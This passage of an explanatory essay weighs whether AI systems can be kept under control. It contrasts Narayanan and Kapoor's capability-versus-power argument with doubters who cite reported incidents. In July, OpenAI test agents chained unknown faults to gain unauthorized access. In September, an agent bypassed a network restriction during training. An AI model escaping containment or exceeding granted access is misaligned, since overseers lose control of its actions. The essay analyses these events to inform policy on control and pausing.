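In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally against fears of losing control of AI. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A highly capable system with no access to money or machinery can do little, and people decide how much access to give it. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work long before a business let it make important decisions.

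Defenders would rely on ordinary engineering controls, many of which predate modern AI. A program should have only the permissions its job requires, a circuit breaker should cut it off when it behaves strangely, and people should monitor and audit what it does. Defenders can also use AI themselves. None of this requires anyone to work out a network's aims, so if the controls hold, opacity matters much less.

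People who doubt this reply that engineers designed such safeguards for weaker systems. A bank's controls are designed for a thief who gets tired and can't try thousands of approaches at once. OpenAI had tested its barriers before July, and the agents still got through by combining unknown faults. They gained access that nobody had chosen to give them, and they did it during a test, before any customer had to decide whether to trust the model. Requiring the model to prove reliable in minor work therefore offered no protection.

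The July attack also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hugging Face cut the agents off within about two days, using ordinary security work and AI tools, and the known damage was limited. OpenAI had left its monitors off and had connected the test machines to a shared service with internet access, so the attack was not a fair test of careful controls. It is uncertain whether defenders will improve as fast as the systems they have to contain. Agents like these could remain an expensive security problem if defenders keep up, but a system could gain power without anyone granting it if they fall behind.

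### Whether people would choose to stop

The companies involved stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It says the cost and the delay to its research were significant. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations that month and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

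In September, another OpenAI agent bypassed a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped the run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI has since reported test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of that work has presumably resumed.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when to start again. A long halt would be harder to agree on. If five companies each contributed equally to a risk, one that stopped alone would remove a fifth of it and bear the whole cost of stopping. Governments face the same problem with each other, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty.

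People also need to know when to stop. OpenAI paused evaluations in early July, and the agents did not prevent it. The company restarted the evaluations because the decision-makers thought they had dealt with a security fault. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This helps only if something raises the alert. Opacity makes it harder to know when to stop, because the drawbacks of a delay are easy to see, while the danger of restarting may be hidden in weights that nobody can read.
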